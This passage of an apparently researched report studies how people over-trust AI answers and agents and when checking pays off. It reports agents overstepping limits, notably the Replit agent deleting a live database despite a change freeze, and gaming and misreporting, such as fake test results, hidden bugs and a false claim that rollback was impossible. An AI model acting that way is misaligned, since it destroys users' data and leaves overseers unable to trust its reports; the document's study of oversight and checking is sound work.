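In the "No AI" row, agreement means that people reached the same answer as the AI without seeing it. Only the first-person hedge had a statistically significant effect on agreement and accuracy. It raised accuracy by about nine points, mostly because people accepted fewer wrong answers. But when the AI was wrong, people who saw this hedge still did much worse than people who had no AI.

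The AI's answer seems to have replaced searching. Participants reported basing about 93% of their answers on an internet search when they had no AI, compared with 19% when they saw the AI without hedges. They also took longer with the AI, at 2.1 minutes per question compared with 1.6 without it. This AI was wrong half the time, which is unusually often, so these results don't mean that people would generally do better without AI.

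How often people rely on an answer depends on its exact wording. In the *Relying on the Unreliable* experiment, people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's", and 96% for "I am certain it's". The published percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences between phrases may be due to chance.

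Kim's participants, by contrast, still agreed with more than 70% of the hedged answers. The trivia task used simulated answers, whereas Kim's answers included an explanation and links after the hedge. The explanation may have undone much of the hedge's effect, which would fit Steyvers and colleagues' finding that longer explanations raise confidence.

Showing uncertainty with numbers or colors doesn't necessarily work better than expressing it in words. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, another saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each argument, and the fourth saw every word shaded red according to how low a probability the model assigned it.

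The shading raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, while the other displays made no significant difference. The diagram made people check less. Compared with the group without uncertainty information, they clicked a link on 32% of questions rather than 56%, and searched the web on 25% rather than 34%. None of the displays improved accuracy, which stayed between 62% and 66%.

Word shading may have reassured people because a false statement can consist almost entirely of predictable words, which stay pale. The diagram may have looked like a check that someone had already done. One participant who saw it said further checking seemed unnecessary because the tool had summarized "all key information". The experiment shows that a detailed display of poor uncertainty estimates can discourage people from looking elsewhere. Good estimates might still be useful, since the researchers deliberately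 left the model's scores unadjusted, and such scores are often too confident.

### Fluency and citations

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which people took fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign that an answer was accurate. Both habits made sense before language models. A person who gave a volume and page number had usually seen the source, because inventing a convincing reference took effort and risked embarrassment. A model can produce an invented reference as easily as a real one, so a detailed reference is now much weaker evidence that an answer is accurate.

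Many people take links as support for an answer without opening them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants who saw the AI's answers said they had based about two thirds of their own answers on their reading of the linked sources, but they had clicked a link for only about a third of their answers. Some of this gap may come from careless reporting, but one participant wrote that if a link's title matched the AI's answer, "I assumed it was the right answer."

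Reading real sources helps, but it can also make people confident in a wrong conclusion. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared people who judged claims with no help, with AI explanations, with retrieved passages, or with both. People without help had low confidence. Those with help averaged above 0.6 on a confidence scale from 0 to 1 even when they were wrong, and retrieved passages made people more confident than explanations did. The time people took was only weakly related to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.10.

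### Automation bias and the cost of checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish it from anchoring, in which people agree with an AI more often if they see its answer before forming their own. They also write that relying on a system can make the problem worse, because people get less practice in the skills they need to notice its mistakes. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation.

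In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from being right. This would explain why the same person checks one answer and not another, which naming a bias doesn't do. For example, few people would send their boss an automatic reply to an important email without reading it, because a bad reply could be embarrassing and reading it takes seconds.

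Five experiments with 731 people in total tested this account. Participants chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with a suggestion from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time. In pilot tests, people working alone were right 83.5% of the time, so participants had no strong reason to trust the AI more than themselves. Overreliance was the share of the AI's wrong suggestions that participants accepted.

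Some participants saw only the exit the AI suggested. Others also saw an explanation, usually the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall. The mazes were grids of 10 by 10 squares (easy), 25 by 25 (medium) or 50 by 50 (hard).

| Comparison | Mazes | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path instead of the answer alone | Easy and medium | No clear difference |
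| Highlighted path instead of the answer alone | Hard | Lower |
| Path written out in words instead of highlighted | Medium and hard | Higher |
| Path written out in words instead of the answer alone | All | No clear difference |
| Path that turns blue after crossing a wall | Hard | Fell to zero |
| 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each right answer | Hard | Lower |

These results fit the account well. An explanation saves almost no effort on an easy maze, because the maze takes little effort to solve. It saves much more on a hard maze, where checking whether a highlighted line crosses a wall is far quicker than finding the path. A list such as "left, up, right" describes the same path, but the reader has to trace each step on the maze, which removes most of that saving. The zero for the blue path comes from only 15 people, so the true rate may be above zero, but it suggests that people don't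 stick with an AI's answer when they can plainly see that it is wrong.

The maze explanations always exposed the error, which a language model's explanations often fail to do. A model can support a wrong answer with equally wrong reasons. This probably explains why explanations helped in the hard mazes but not in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. A quotation that readers can find in a linked document is more like the highlighted path, but checking a page of plausible reasoning may take as much effort as answering the original question.

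Even when people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, overconfidence can mislead them, because they can only weigh the chance of an error as they perceive it. If someone believes an answer is 95% likely to be right and the true figure is 75%, the expected benefit of checking is five times what she thinks it is. She may have sensible reasons for skipping the check and still be making a bad decision. That could be what happened to Wu. His whole crop was at stake, but higher stakes encourage checking only if the person thinks an error is a real possibility.

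### When others don't check

People can also learn from their colleagues how much checking is normal. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) explored this in a computer simulation with 400 artificial users. On each task, a user could work alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or check it. Users updated their trust in the AI from the results, but they learned whether an answer was correct only if they checked it. Accepting an answer unchecked gave them a less precise and too favorable impression.

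The simulation measured overreliance by counting each wrong answer accepted without checking as 1 and each partly right one as one half. When users only shared their experience of the AI with neighbors, their opinions grew more alike, but average overreliance stayed at about 0.30. It rose to about 0.51 when users also became more inclined to accept answers unchecked after seeing their neighbors do so. Making checks visible to neighbors reversed the rise.

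The simulation was built on the assumption that unchecked use is contagious, so it is not evidence that people behave this way. It does suggest an effect that an office could test, which is that talking about how good a tool is may do little harm, while watching colleagues skip the check may do a lot.

### Invented citations in court

Court filings are a good test of these explanations because cited cases are easy to check. The lawyer can look them up, and a judge or opponent may do the same. In 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. According to the court's order, one of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it had answered yes. Asking the same model again doesn't verify its answer, because the same error may produce both answers.

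Many others have made the same mistake since. Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. The list grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). On 12 October 2026 it had 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the vendor Vaquill. It therefore grew by about three cases a day in the second half of 2025 and about five a day after that.

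These figures can't show how often people fail to check. Nobody knows how many filings use AI, and the list leaves out invented citations that no court noticed. Some of the growth may also come from courts looking harder. Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. They may not know where to look up a case or what a real citation looks like, so checking takes them more effort.

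Lawyers don't have that excuse. A federal judge barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs in a Massachusetts insurance dispute after finding inaccurate and fictitious citations in three of his filings. The lawyer also had to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's legal costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. Even after being caught, lawyers sometimes repeat the mistake. Masnick reported on Techdirt in June 2026 that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, had filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases.

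The effort of checking is a poor explanation for these cases on its own. Looking up one citation takes a few minutes, and a fake one can damage a career. A brief may contain dozens of citations, which makes checking tedious, but more likely the lawyers had little doubt the cases were real, because a case name with a court, a year and a page number looks as if somebody has already checked it.

### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

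Several people can read a document without any of them checking its sources. In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a report on its system for penalizing welfare recipients. The department was paying Deloitte Australia about A$440,000 for the report, which cited academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the problem because the report credited a law professor he knew of with a book that was outside her field and that he had never heard of.

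In October 2025 Deloitte agreed to repay the last installment of its fee. In a corrected version, it disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o model, though it did not confirm that the model had caused the errors. Rudge knew the field, so the check took him almost no effort. Anyone else would have had to search for each work, and a reader at the department may well have assumed that the firm had already done so.

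### Too many warnings

Even if hedges reduce overreliance, putting one on every answer could make people reject right answers or stop reading the hedges.

There is some evidence that hedges lead people to reject right answers. In Kim's experiment, adding "I'm not sure, but" to a right answer lowered participants' accuracy by three or four percentage points, and adding "It's not clear, but" lowered it by about 12. On wrong answers, the same hedges raised accuracy by about 8 and 15 points, respectively. The gains were larger than the losses, but half the AI's answers were wrong. If an AI were right 90% of the time, adding hedges at random would lower accuracy by about two points with "I'm not sure, but" and nine with "It's not clear, but". These rough figures come from an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that "I'm not sure, but" improves accuracy only on answers with less than about a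 70% chance of being right. That threshold would be higher where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

Hedging some answers also affects how people treat the rest. When the AI was right and didn't hedge, participants who saw "It's not clear, but" on half the answers were right 95% of the time, compared with 89% for those who never saw a hedge. They seem to have read the absence of a hedge as a good sign. That helps if the model hedges the answers it is likely to get wrong, but otherwise it could lead people to accept wrong answers that carry no hedge.

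Frequent hedging can also put people off the system. Participants who saw first-person hedges rated their willingness to rely on it at 2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.3 without hedges. One called it "very non-committal" and therefore hard to trust. That was a reasonable reaction to a system that was wrong half the time, but a developer whose model is usually right could lose users by having it hedge often.

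The evidence that people stop reading warnings is weaker. Kim's participants answered eight questions in about 20 minutes, which is too short to show whether they would stop reading warnings after months of use. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar fatigue among people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions. Wu had used his app for more than a year without noticing its small print.

A warning shown above every answer, like the one in Villavicencio's study, can at most lower a reader's initial expectation that an answer is right, and experience may do that better. Many of the participants said they checked because they knew AI makes mistakes, and some had seen it make them before.

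## What changes when an AI agent acts on its own answers

Wu still had to buy the chemicals and get them sprayed, so he had time to reconsider the app's plan. Suppose instead that an agent handles everything and wrongly assumes that fomesafen is safe on sesame. It works out the dose for ten hectares, compares prices, orders the right quantity and books a drone for the next dry morning. Each of these steps is correct if the assumption is true, so checking the arithmetic, the receipt or the booking would not reveal the mistake.

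Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's incident log. A user told a coding agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although the job could have belonged to someone else. A chatbot that made the same wrong guess would only have printed the name of a job, and the user could have corrected it.

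Small mistakes can also do a lot of damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. In one, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". On many systems that character also stands for the user's home directory, and the command deleted the whole directory.

### Errors over many steps

If a task has n independent steps and each is right with probability p, all of them are right with probability pⁿ. For 20 steps at 98%, that is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. About a third of runs therefore contain at least one error, even though each step is wrong only one time in fifty. To get all 20 steps right in 95% of runs, each step must be right about 99.7% of the time.

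The result changes if the agent corrects some of its errors or if the errors are linked, even though each step in the table is still wrong 2% of the time before any correction.

| Assumption about errors | Runs that end with all 20 steps right |
|---|---|
| Independent, never corrected | 67% |
| Independent, half corrected | 82% |
| Independent, three quarters corrected | 90% |
| All in the same 2% of runs | 98% |

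An agent can correct an error only if it notices the error and can still reverse it. A coding agent that runs tests after each change can often do both. An agent that has paid the wrong supplier may get no error message and be unable to recover the money.

The last row, where errors are fully linked, has the fewest failed runs, but those runs go wrong at every step. The average is 0.4 wrong steps per run whether errors are independent or fully linked. A failed run usually has only one or two wrong steps when errors are independent, but all 20 are wrong when errors are fully linked, much as one false belief about a herbicide would spoil every purchase and booking based on it.

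An early mistake can also make later ones more likely, which increases the damage and makes it harder to repair. This doesn't lower the 67% chance of finishing without an error if the 98% is the accuracy of a step when all earlier steps were right, because the run has already failed at the first error.

### Whether agents know when they will fail

An agent could safely do more on its own if it gave a reliable warning before failing. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do this on 100 programming tasks, which required changing an average of about 107 lines of code. For each task, another agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, during it, and after reading the finished patch (the set of code changes).

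| Model | Actual success | Average forecast after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models greatly overestimated how often they succeeded. Reading the patch didn't help them tell success from failure and may have made them slightly worse at it, though 100 tasks are too few to be sure. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible patch raises the model's confidence, whereas a forecast made beforehand has to be based on how hard the task is.

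Claude's doubts during a task were no more useful. Its average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three quarters of the way through, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. Stopping the agent when its confidence dropped would therefore have stopped many runs that would have succeeded. *Last Step Matters* (2026) also found that uncertainty partway through long research tasks was of limited use for predicting failure. The agents in that study often abandoned one line of search for another, so early doubts may have concerned work that didn't affect the final answer.

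Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs worked better than asking it for an ordinary review. One patch that failed had added a missing field to a list. In an ordinary review, the agent estimated an 85% chance that the patch was correct. When told to look for bugs, it noticed that another part of the program would still drop the field, and estimated 25%.

Across the three models, ordinary reviews rated 72% of failing patches at least 70% likely to succeed, compared with 45% for bug-hunting reviews. About 28 of every 100 patches worked. A team that approved every patch rated 70% or higher would therefore accept about 52 failing patches per 100 reviewed with ordinary reviews and 32 with bug-hunting reviews. For GPT-5.2 Codex, the bug-hunting instructions only lowered all the forecasts by about the same amount, so recalibrating the forecasts from ordinary reviews worked better.

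Asking several models doesn't solve the problem either. Kaddour and colleagues found that all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks before the work began, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### Asking or assuming

Agents also fail because they haven't been given information they need. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks and removed or blurred one kind of information at a time: the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints on what the agent may do. They ran five models in four harnesses, the programs that carry out a model's commands and return the results to it. They graded the agents against all the original constraints, including those the agents had not received.

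| Information given | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When a request leaves out the goal or context, the user usually notices because the work isn't done. Without the constraints, agents finish as often as they do with complete instructions, but they break rules they were never given, for example by opening protected files. Many workplaces have rules that nobody thinks to write in a request.

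In three of the four harnesses, agents asked for information or permission in only 9% to 11% of the runs with incomplete instructions. In the fourth, NullClaw, they asked in 27%, so the software around a model can greatly affect how often it asks. Nobody answered these requests, so the researchers estimated the effect of answers by substituting results from runs with complete instructions. Estimated success rose from 12.5% to about 37% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3% when the constraints were missing. An agent can see that it has no goal but has little reason to suspect a missing constraint, and the 3% figure implies that agents asked in roughly 4% of the runs with missing constraints.

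Running the same agent again helps less than its average success rate would lead one to expect. DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded in about 25% of its runs with incomplete instructions. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 57% of the time. Huang and colleagues found that the actual figure was 40%, because failures were concentrated in particular tasks and kinds of missing information.

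Agents do much better when their instructions tell them to ask questions first. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 software projects from real jobs on the freelancing site Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. Another model played the client and used the full requirements to answer the agent's questions. The table shows how many projects passed every acceptance test.

| Model | No contact with the client | Questions before starting | Full requirements from the start |
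|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |

The gain from asking is probably larger here than in ordinary work, because the tests depend on exact details that an agent could hardly guess, such as the format of the program's output. But the models did much worse than with the full requirements, even though they could ask as many questions as they liked. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models tested, delivered only 67 of the projects after asking questions.

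Agents can still get requirements wrong after the client answers their questions. Li and colleagues found that, depending on the model, agents misstated 3% to 6% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. Asking more questions doesn't always help. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which also studied programming tasks, found that excess questions can waste users' effort and fill the agent's context with irrelevant information.

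### What agents report afterwards

Once an agent has finished, its report may be the user's only account of what happened. Zhong and colleagues examined how agents reacted in cases of confirmed harm and demonstrated attacks. Where the reaction was known, 68% of the agents carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, 21% recognised the harm and apologised, and 11% gave a false account, such as fake test results or a claim to have fixed bugs that were still there. These figures don't show how often agents misreport in general, because people tend to publish the striking cases.

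Many of the agents in the first group probably didn't have the information they needed. A command can delete files without printing anything, and one agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. The researchers built a file system that shows the agent every change a command has made and lets it undo them. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight of the 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes looked like part of the job. A list of changes wouldn't stop an agent from inventing test results, but the user could compare it with the agent's report.

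### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. On 17 July he was delighted and called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. The next day he complained that the agent was hiding bugs with fake data and fake reports, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

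Then the agent deleted the app's live database, although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without permission and had panicked when database queries came back empty. The claim that it panicked deserves no more trust than the reasons models give for their wrong answers.

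When Lemkin asked about getting the data back, the agent replied that it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, was impossible. This was also wrong, and on 19 July Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's own quick-start guide said rollbacks included database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, he could have lost data that was still recoverable. He told Fortune that in hindsight he would have challenged the claim.

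The freeze failed because it was only an instruction, which the agent could disregard. When Lemkin tried another freeze on 20 July, the agent broke it within seconds, by his account. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The company then began automatically separating development databases from live ones, which doesn't depend on the agent following instructions. It also improved rollbacks and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. Most of the other details come from Lemkin's posts, including his screenshots of the agent's messages.

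### Approval prompts

An approval prompt gives a person the chance to stop an action before it takes effect. But user review contributed to 105 of the 290 cases that Zhong and colleagues collected. In 80 of them, the action had gone ahead under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. (Some cases involved both.)

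An approval prompt is uninformative if it shows a command but not what the command will do. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in that file. A person could read the whole prompt and still approve something harmful.

The 105 cases don't show how often prompts fail, because nobody publishes a report when a prompt works. The 80 cases of automatic approval also don't prove that a prompt would have prevented the harm. The model's mistakes contributed to 168 cases and weaknesses in the harness to 218, so problems with user review were the least common of the three causes.

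In an earlier count, Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a rate of 97%. A high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless.

The same announcement describes an experiment that provides better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database. Anthropic was also arguing for a feature that replaces these prompts. Still, the refusal rate was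 so low that other people could be only slightly less careful, and well-founded trust does not easily explain the drop over a session, because the command was plainly dangerous.

Approval also rises over longer periods. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments per review fell by 22%. Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient overall. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found that approval still rose with experience after accounting for the date and size of each change.

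Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, but they had no measure of whether the agents' code had improved. Better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. Reviewers might also have learned which tasks to give an agent.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, as reproduced by CFA UK, reports Anthropic's finding that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may be supervising the whole task instead of approving each step, which could be a sensible use of their attention.

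### Fewer prompts or more

The main argument for fewer permission prompts is that people who get too many stop reading them or turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed, and nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that let almost any command through. In *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), one software developer said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

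Anthropic's alternative to prompts, auto mode, uses a second model to check actions and block dangerous ones. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the experiment, or 89%. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it missed. Adding prompts for people this inattentive would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped by less than one percentage point.

One reason to keep some prompts is that the user may know something neither model does. An earlier version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the second model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, "Clean up the PR" doesn't clearly give permission to overwrite a shared project's history, but the person who wrote it knows whether it was meant to. A second model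 also has no better way than the agent to know an unwritten rule, like those removed in the AM-Bench tasks.

Some mistakes are also too serious to leave to an imperfect filter. In 40% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the harm was recoverable, the loss was permanent. Mitchell and colleagues add that people who stop following an agent's work lose the awareness they need to step in when something goes wrong, and argue for deliberate interruptions at strategic points. That is a good reason to keep people involved, but asking for their approval does little to keep them aware if they approve without reading.

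The evidence supports showing fewer permission prompts for routine actions that are easy to undo, but Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. People seem more willing to object when asked what they want, since Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of permission prompts. Some of those rejections are probably matters of taste, though, and several developers told Felder and colleagues that they had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. Even an attentive user needs enough information to catch a mistake. A prompt to delete a job by its number would have been little help to the person who said "cancel my job" unless it also gave the owner's name.

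## Deciding what to check before acting, and how

Checking every answer would use up much of the time that an AI saves, so users have to choose which ones to check. A check is worth making if the loss it can be expected to prevent is larger than its cost. Let p be the chance that the answer is right, d the chance that the check catches an error if there is one, H the loss prevented by catching it, and c the cost of the check. The rule is then to check when

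(1 − p) × d × H > c.

Suppose an agent is about to pay a supplier, and a payment to the wrong account would lose $500. A phone call would catch 80% of such errors and cost $15 in someone's time. The agent's stated confidence in the account is 98%. If that is accurate, the call saves 0.02 × 0.8 × 500 = $8 on average, which is less than it costs, so the user skips it. But if the agent is right only 80% of the time when its stated confidence is 98%, the call saves 0.20 × 0.8 × 500 = $80 on average, and skipping it loses a net $65 per payment.

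The two sides are equal when p = 1 − c / (d × H), which is 96.25% here. This threshold rises with the size of the loss. As with the threshold for answering, overconfidence changes the decision only when it moves p across the threshold.

| Loss prevented, H | Skip the $15 check only if p is above |
|---|---|
| $50 | 62.5% |
| $500 | 96.25% |
| $5,000 | 99.6% |
| $50,000 | 99.96% |

A weak check may cost more than it saves, even when errors are common. In Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts, the testers refused only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. A check that caught the same share of errors would save an average of 0.20 × 0.136 × $500 = $13.60 per payment, less than it costs.

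A second check is worth less than the first because fewer errors remain. Of 100 payments at a true p of 80%, 20 are wrong, and the phone call catches 16 of them. Of the 84 payments that pass, 4 are still wrong. Another $15 check is worth making only if it catches at least 63% of the errors the call missed, and a second call to the same person probably wouldn't catch that many.

The rule leaves out false alarms. If a check rejects a share f of the right answers and each false alarm loses G, the saving falls by p × f × G. For example, if p = 0.8 and the check rejects 5% of right answers, losing $100 each time, the saving falls by $4 per payment.

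### Mistakes that can be undone

H is smaller than the full damage if someone would notice the mistake later and could reverse it. Let D be the damage if the mistake stands, R the cost of repairing it, and r the chance that someone notices and repairs it in time. Then

H = r × R + (1 − r) × D.

If D is $500, R is $20 and r is 95%, H is only $44. Even at a true p of 80%, the phone call would save about $7, so the user can skip it. If r is 50%, H is $260 and the call would save about $42, so it is again worth making.

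Some developers seem to reason this way. Those who told Felder and colleagues about accepting plans they didn't fully understand often explained that the change was reversible or that they would inspect the result anyway. One developer later found that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes.

An undo function lowers H only if it still works after the mistake. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a database incident in which the same failure could affect both the live data and the recovery data. If an agent is able to delete the backup, the backup may be lost along with the original, even if the agent was told to leave it alone.

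### When nobody knows p

Often the user has only the agent's stated confidence and a suspicion that it is too high. Suppose the true p in the payment example is either 98% or 80%. Making the call wastes $7 on average if p is 98%, and skipping it loses $65 on average if p is 80%. The call is therefore worth making if there is at least about a 10% chance that p is 80%.

A record of past results gives a better estimate. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, suggest starting from a benchmark result and updating it with the user's own experience. The estimate is α / (α + β), where α counts successes and β counts failures. A user might treat a benchmark success rate of 80% as ten observations, with α = 8 and β = 2. If 19 of the next 20 payments are right, the estimate rises to 27/30, or 90%. The user has to judge how many observations the benchmark should count for.

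This works only if somebody finds out whether each answer was right, so a user who has stopped checking still needs to spot-check a few at random. It also takes more evidence than most people have. To be 95% confident that the agent's accuracy is above the 96.25% threshold, the user would need about 80 checked payments in a row without an error.

The record should also cover the same kind of action as the one being considered. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority within one class of action at a time, without counting evidence from other classes. Renaming a thousand files correctly is little evidence that an agent will handle payments correctly. Wu, the sesame farmer, had received mostly sound answers for more than a year, but probably few of them were about which herbicides kill sesame.

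### What each kind of check can catch

The value of d depends on the kind of error as well as on how carefully someone checks.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the cited source | Invented references, claims the source doesn't support | Errors in the source, better sources left out |
| Recomputing | Slips in arithmetic | Wrong inputs, the wrong formula |
| Running tests | Failures in behaviour the tests cover | Everything else |
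| Dry run | Wrong files, recipients or amounts | Effects the simulation leaves out |
| Second person | Unwritten rules, a misunderstood request | Anything the person can't see or doesn't read |
| Second model | Slips, and false beliefs it doesn't share | False beliefs both models share |

Wu's best check was probably to read the label on the bottle, since local dealers sell fomesafen for soybeans. Recomputing the dose would only have confirmed the amount, not shown that the chemical was wrong.

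It is worth opening a source even when the AI found it, because a link doesn't show that anyone has checked the claim against the source. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) mentions a study that found that AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its search results, regularly contain claims that their cited sources don't support.

A test gives evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's own report. Jarmak cites 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks, in which one model submitted work every time but solved only 44% of its tasks according to an outside test. But tests can also miss unfinished work. In a study by Felder and colleagues, one agent's work passed every acceptance test although the agent had stopped after the server side and left out the planned web and mobile changes.

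A dry run lists what an action would do without doing it. It would have helped with the file named "~", because the list would have shown the user's whole home directory instead of one file.

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, ranks formal proof as the strongest check, followed by executable tests and physical experiments, with human judgment and a model's opinion near the bottom. This order is sensible for how hard each check is to fool, but a person may be the only one who can catch a missing requirement. One developer told Felder and colleagues about a plan made impossible by a network restriction that was documented deep in another team's wiki. Another said that some constraints existed only in people's heads. A test would have covered these constraints only if someone had already known to write it.

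### Asking the same model, or another one

Asking a model to confirm its own answer is the easiest check, but it didn't work for the lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether one of its invented cases was real. It can catch a slip, such as a miscounted letter. If the model has learned something false, though, its second answer will probably reflect the same falsehood, so d is close to zero for that error. Ding and colleagues cite an early example from chemistry in which GPT-4 couldn't reliably tell correct results from flawed ones when evaluating its own work.

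A second model helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both models accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates e₁ and e₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then

share both accept = e₁e₂ + ρ × √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂)).

The next table applies this to a first model that accepts 20% of false claims. The error rates are invented, but the correlations are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured, 0.26 for pairs of models from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. The last column is d.

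| Second model | Its error rate | Correlation | Both accept | First model's errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 0 | 4.0% | 80% |
| Different family | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% | 59% |
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% | 51% |
| Same family, more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% | 68% |

Choosing a model from another company therefore helps less than choosing a more accurate one. Tests by Gorbett and colleagues support this. They used probes of internal activity to test 15 open models with up to 405 billion parameters. With one kind of probe, pairs from different families jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another kind, the figures were 8.9% and 8.4%, so mixing families was slightly worse. The models' written verdicts were about as strongly correlated as the probes. Both models in each pair judged the same fixed claims,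 but Gorbett and colleagues think errors may be more correlated when one model judges text that another has written.

Other recent studies have found stronger overlap. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models from different companies, with no publicly known connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to give the same answer more often when both were wrong. So as models improve, a second model's answer should become more reliable but less independent of the first model's.

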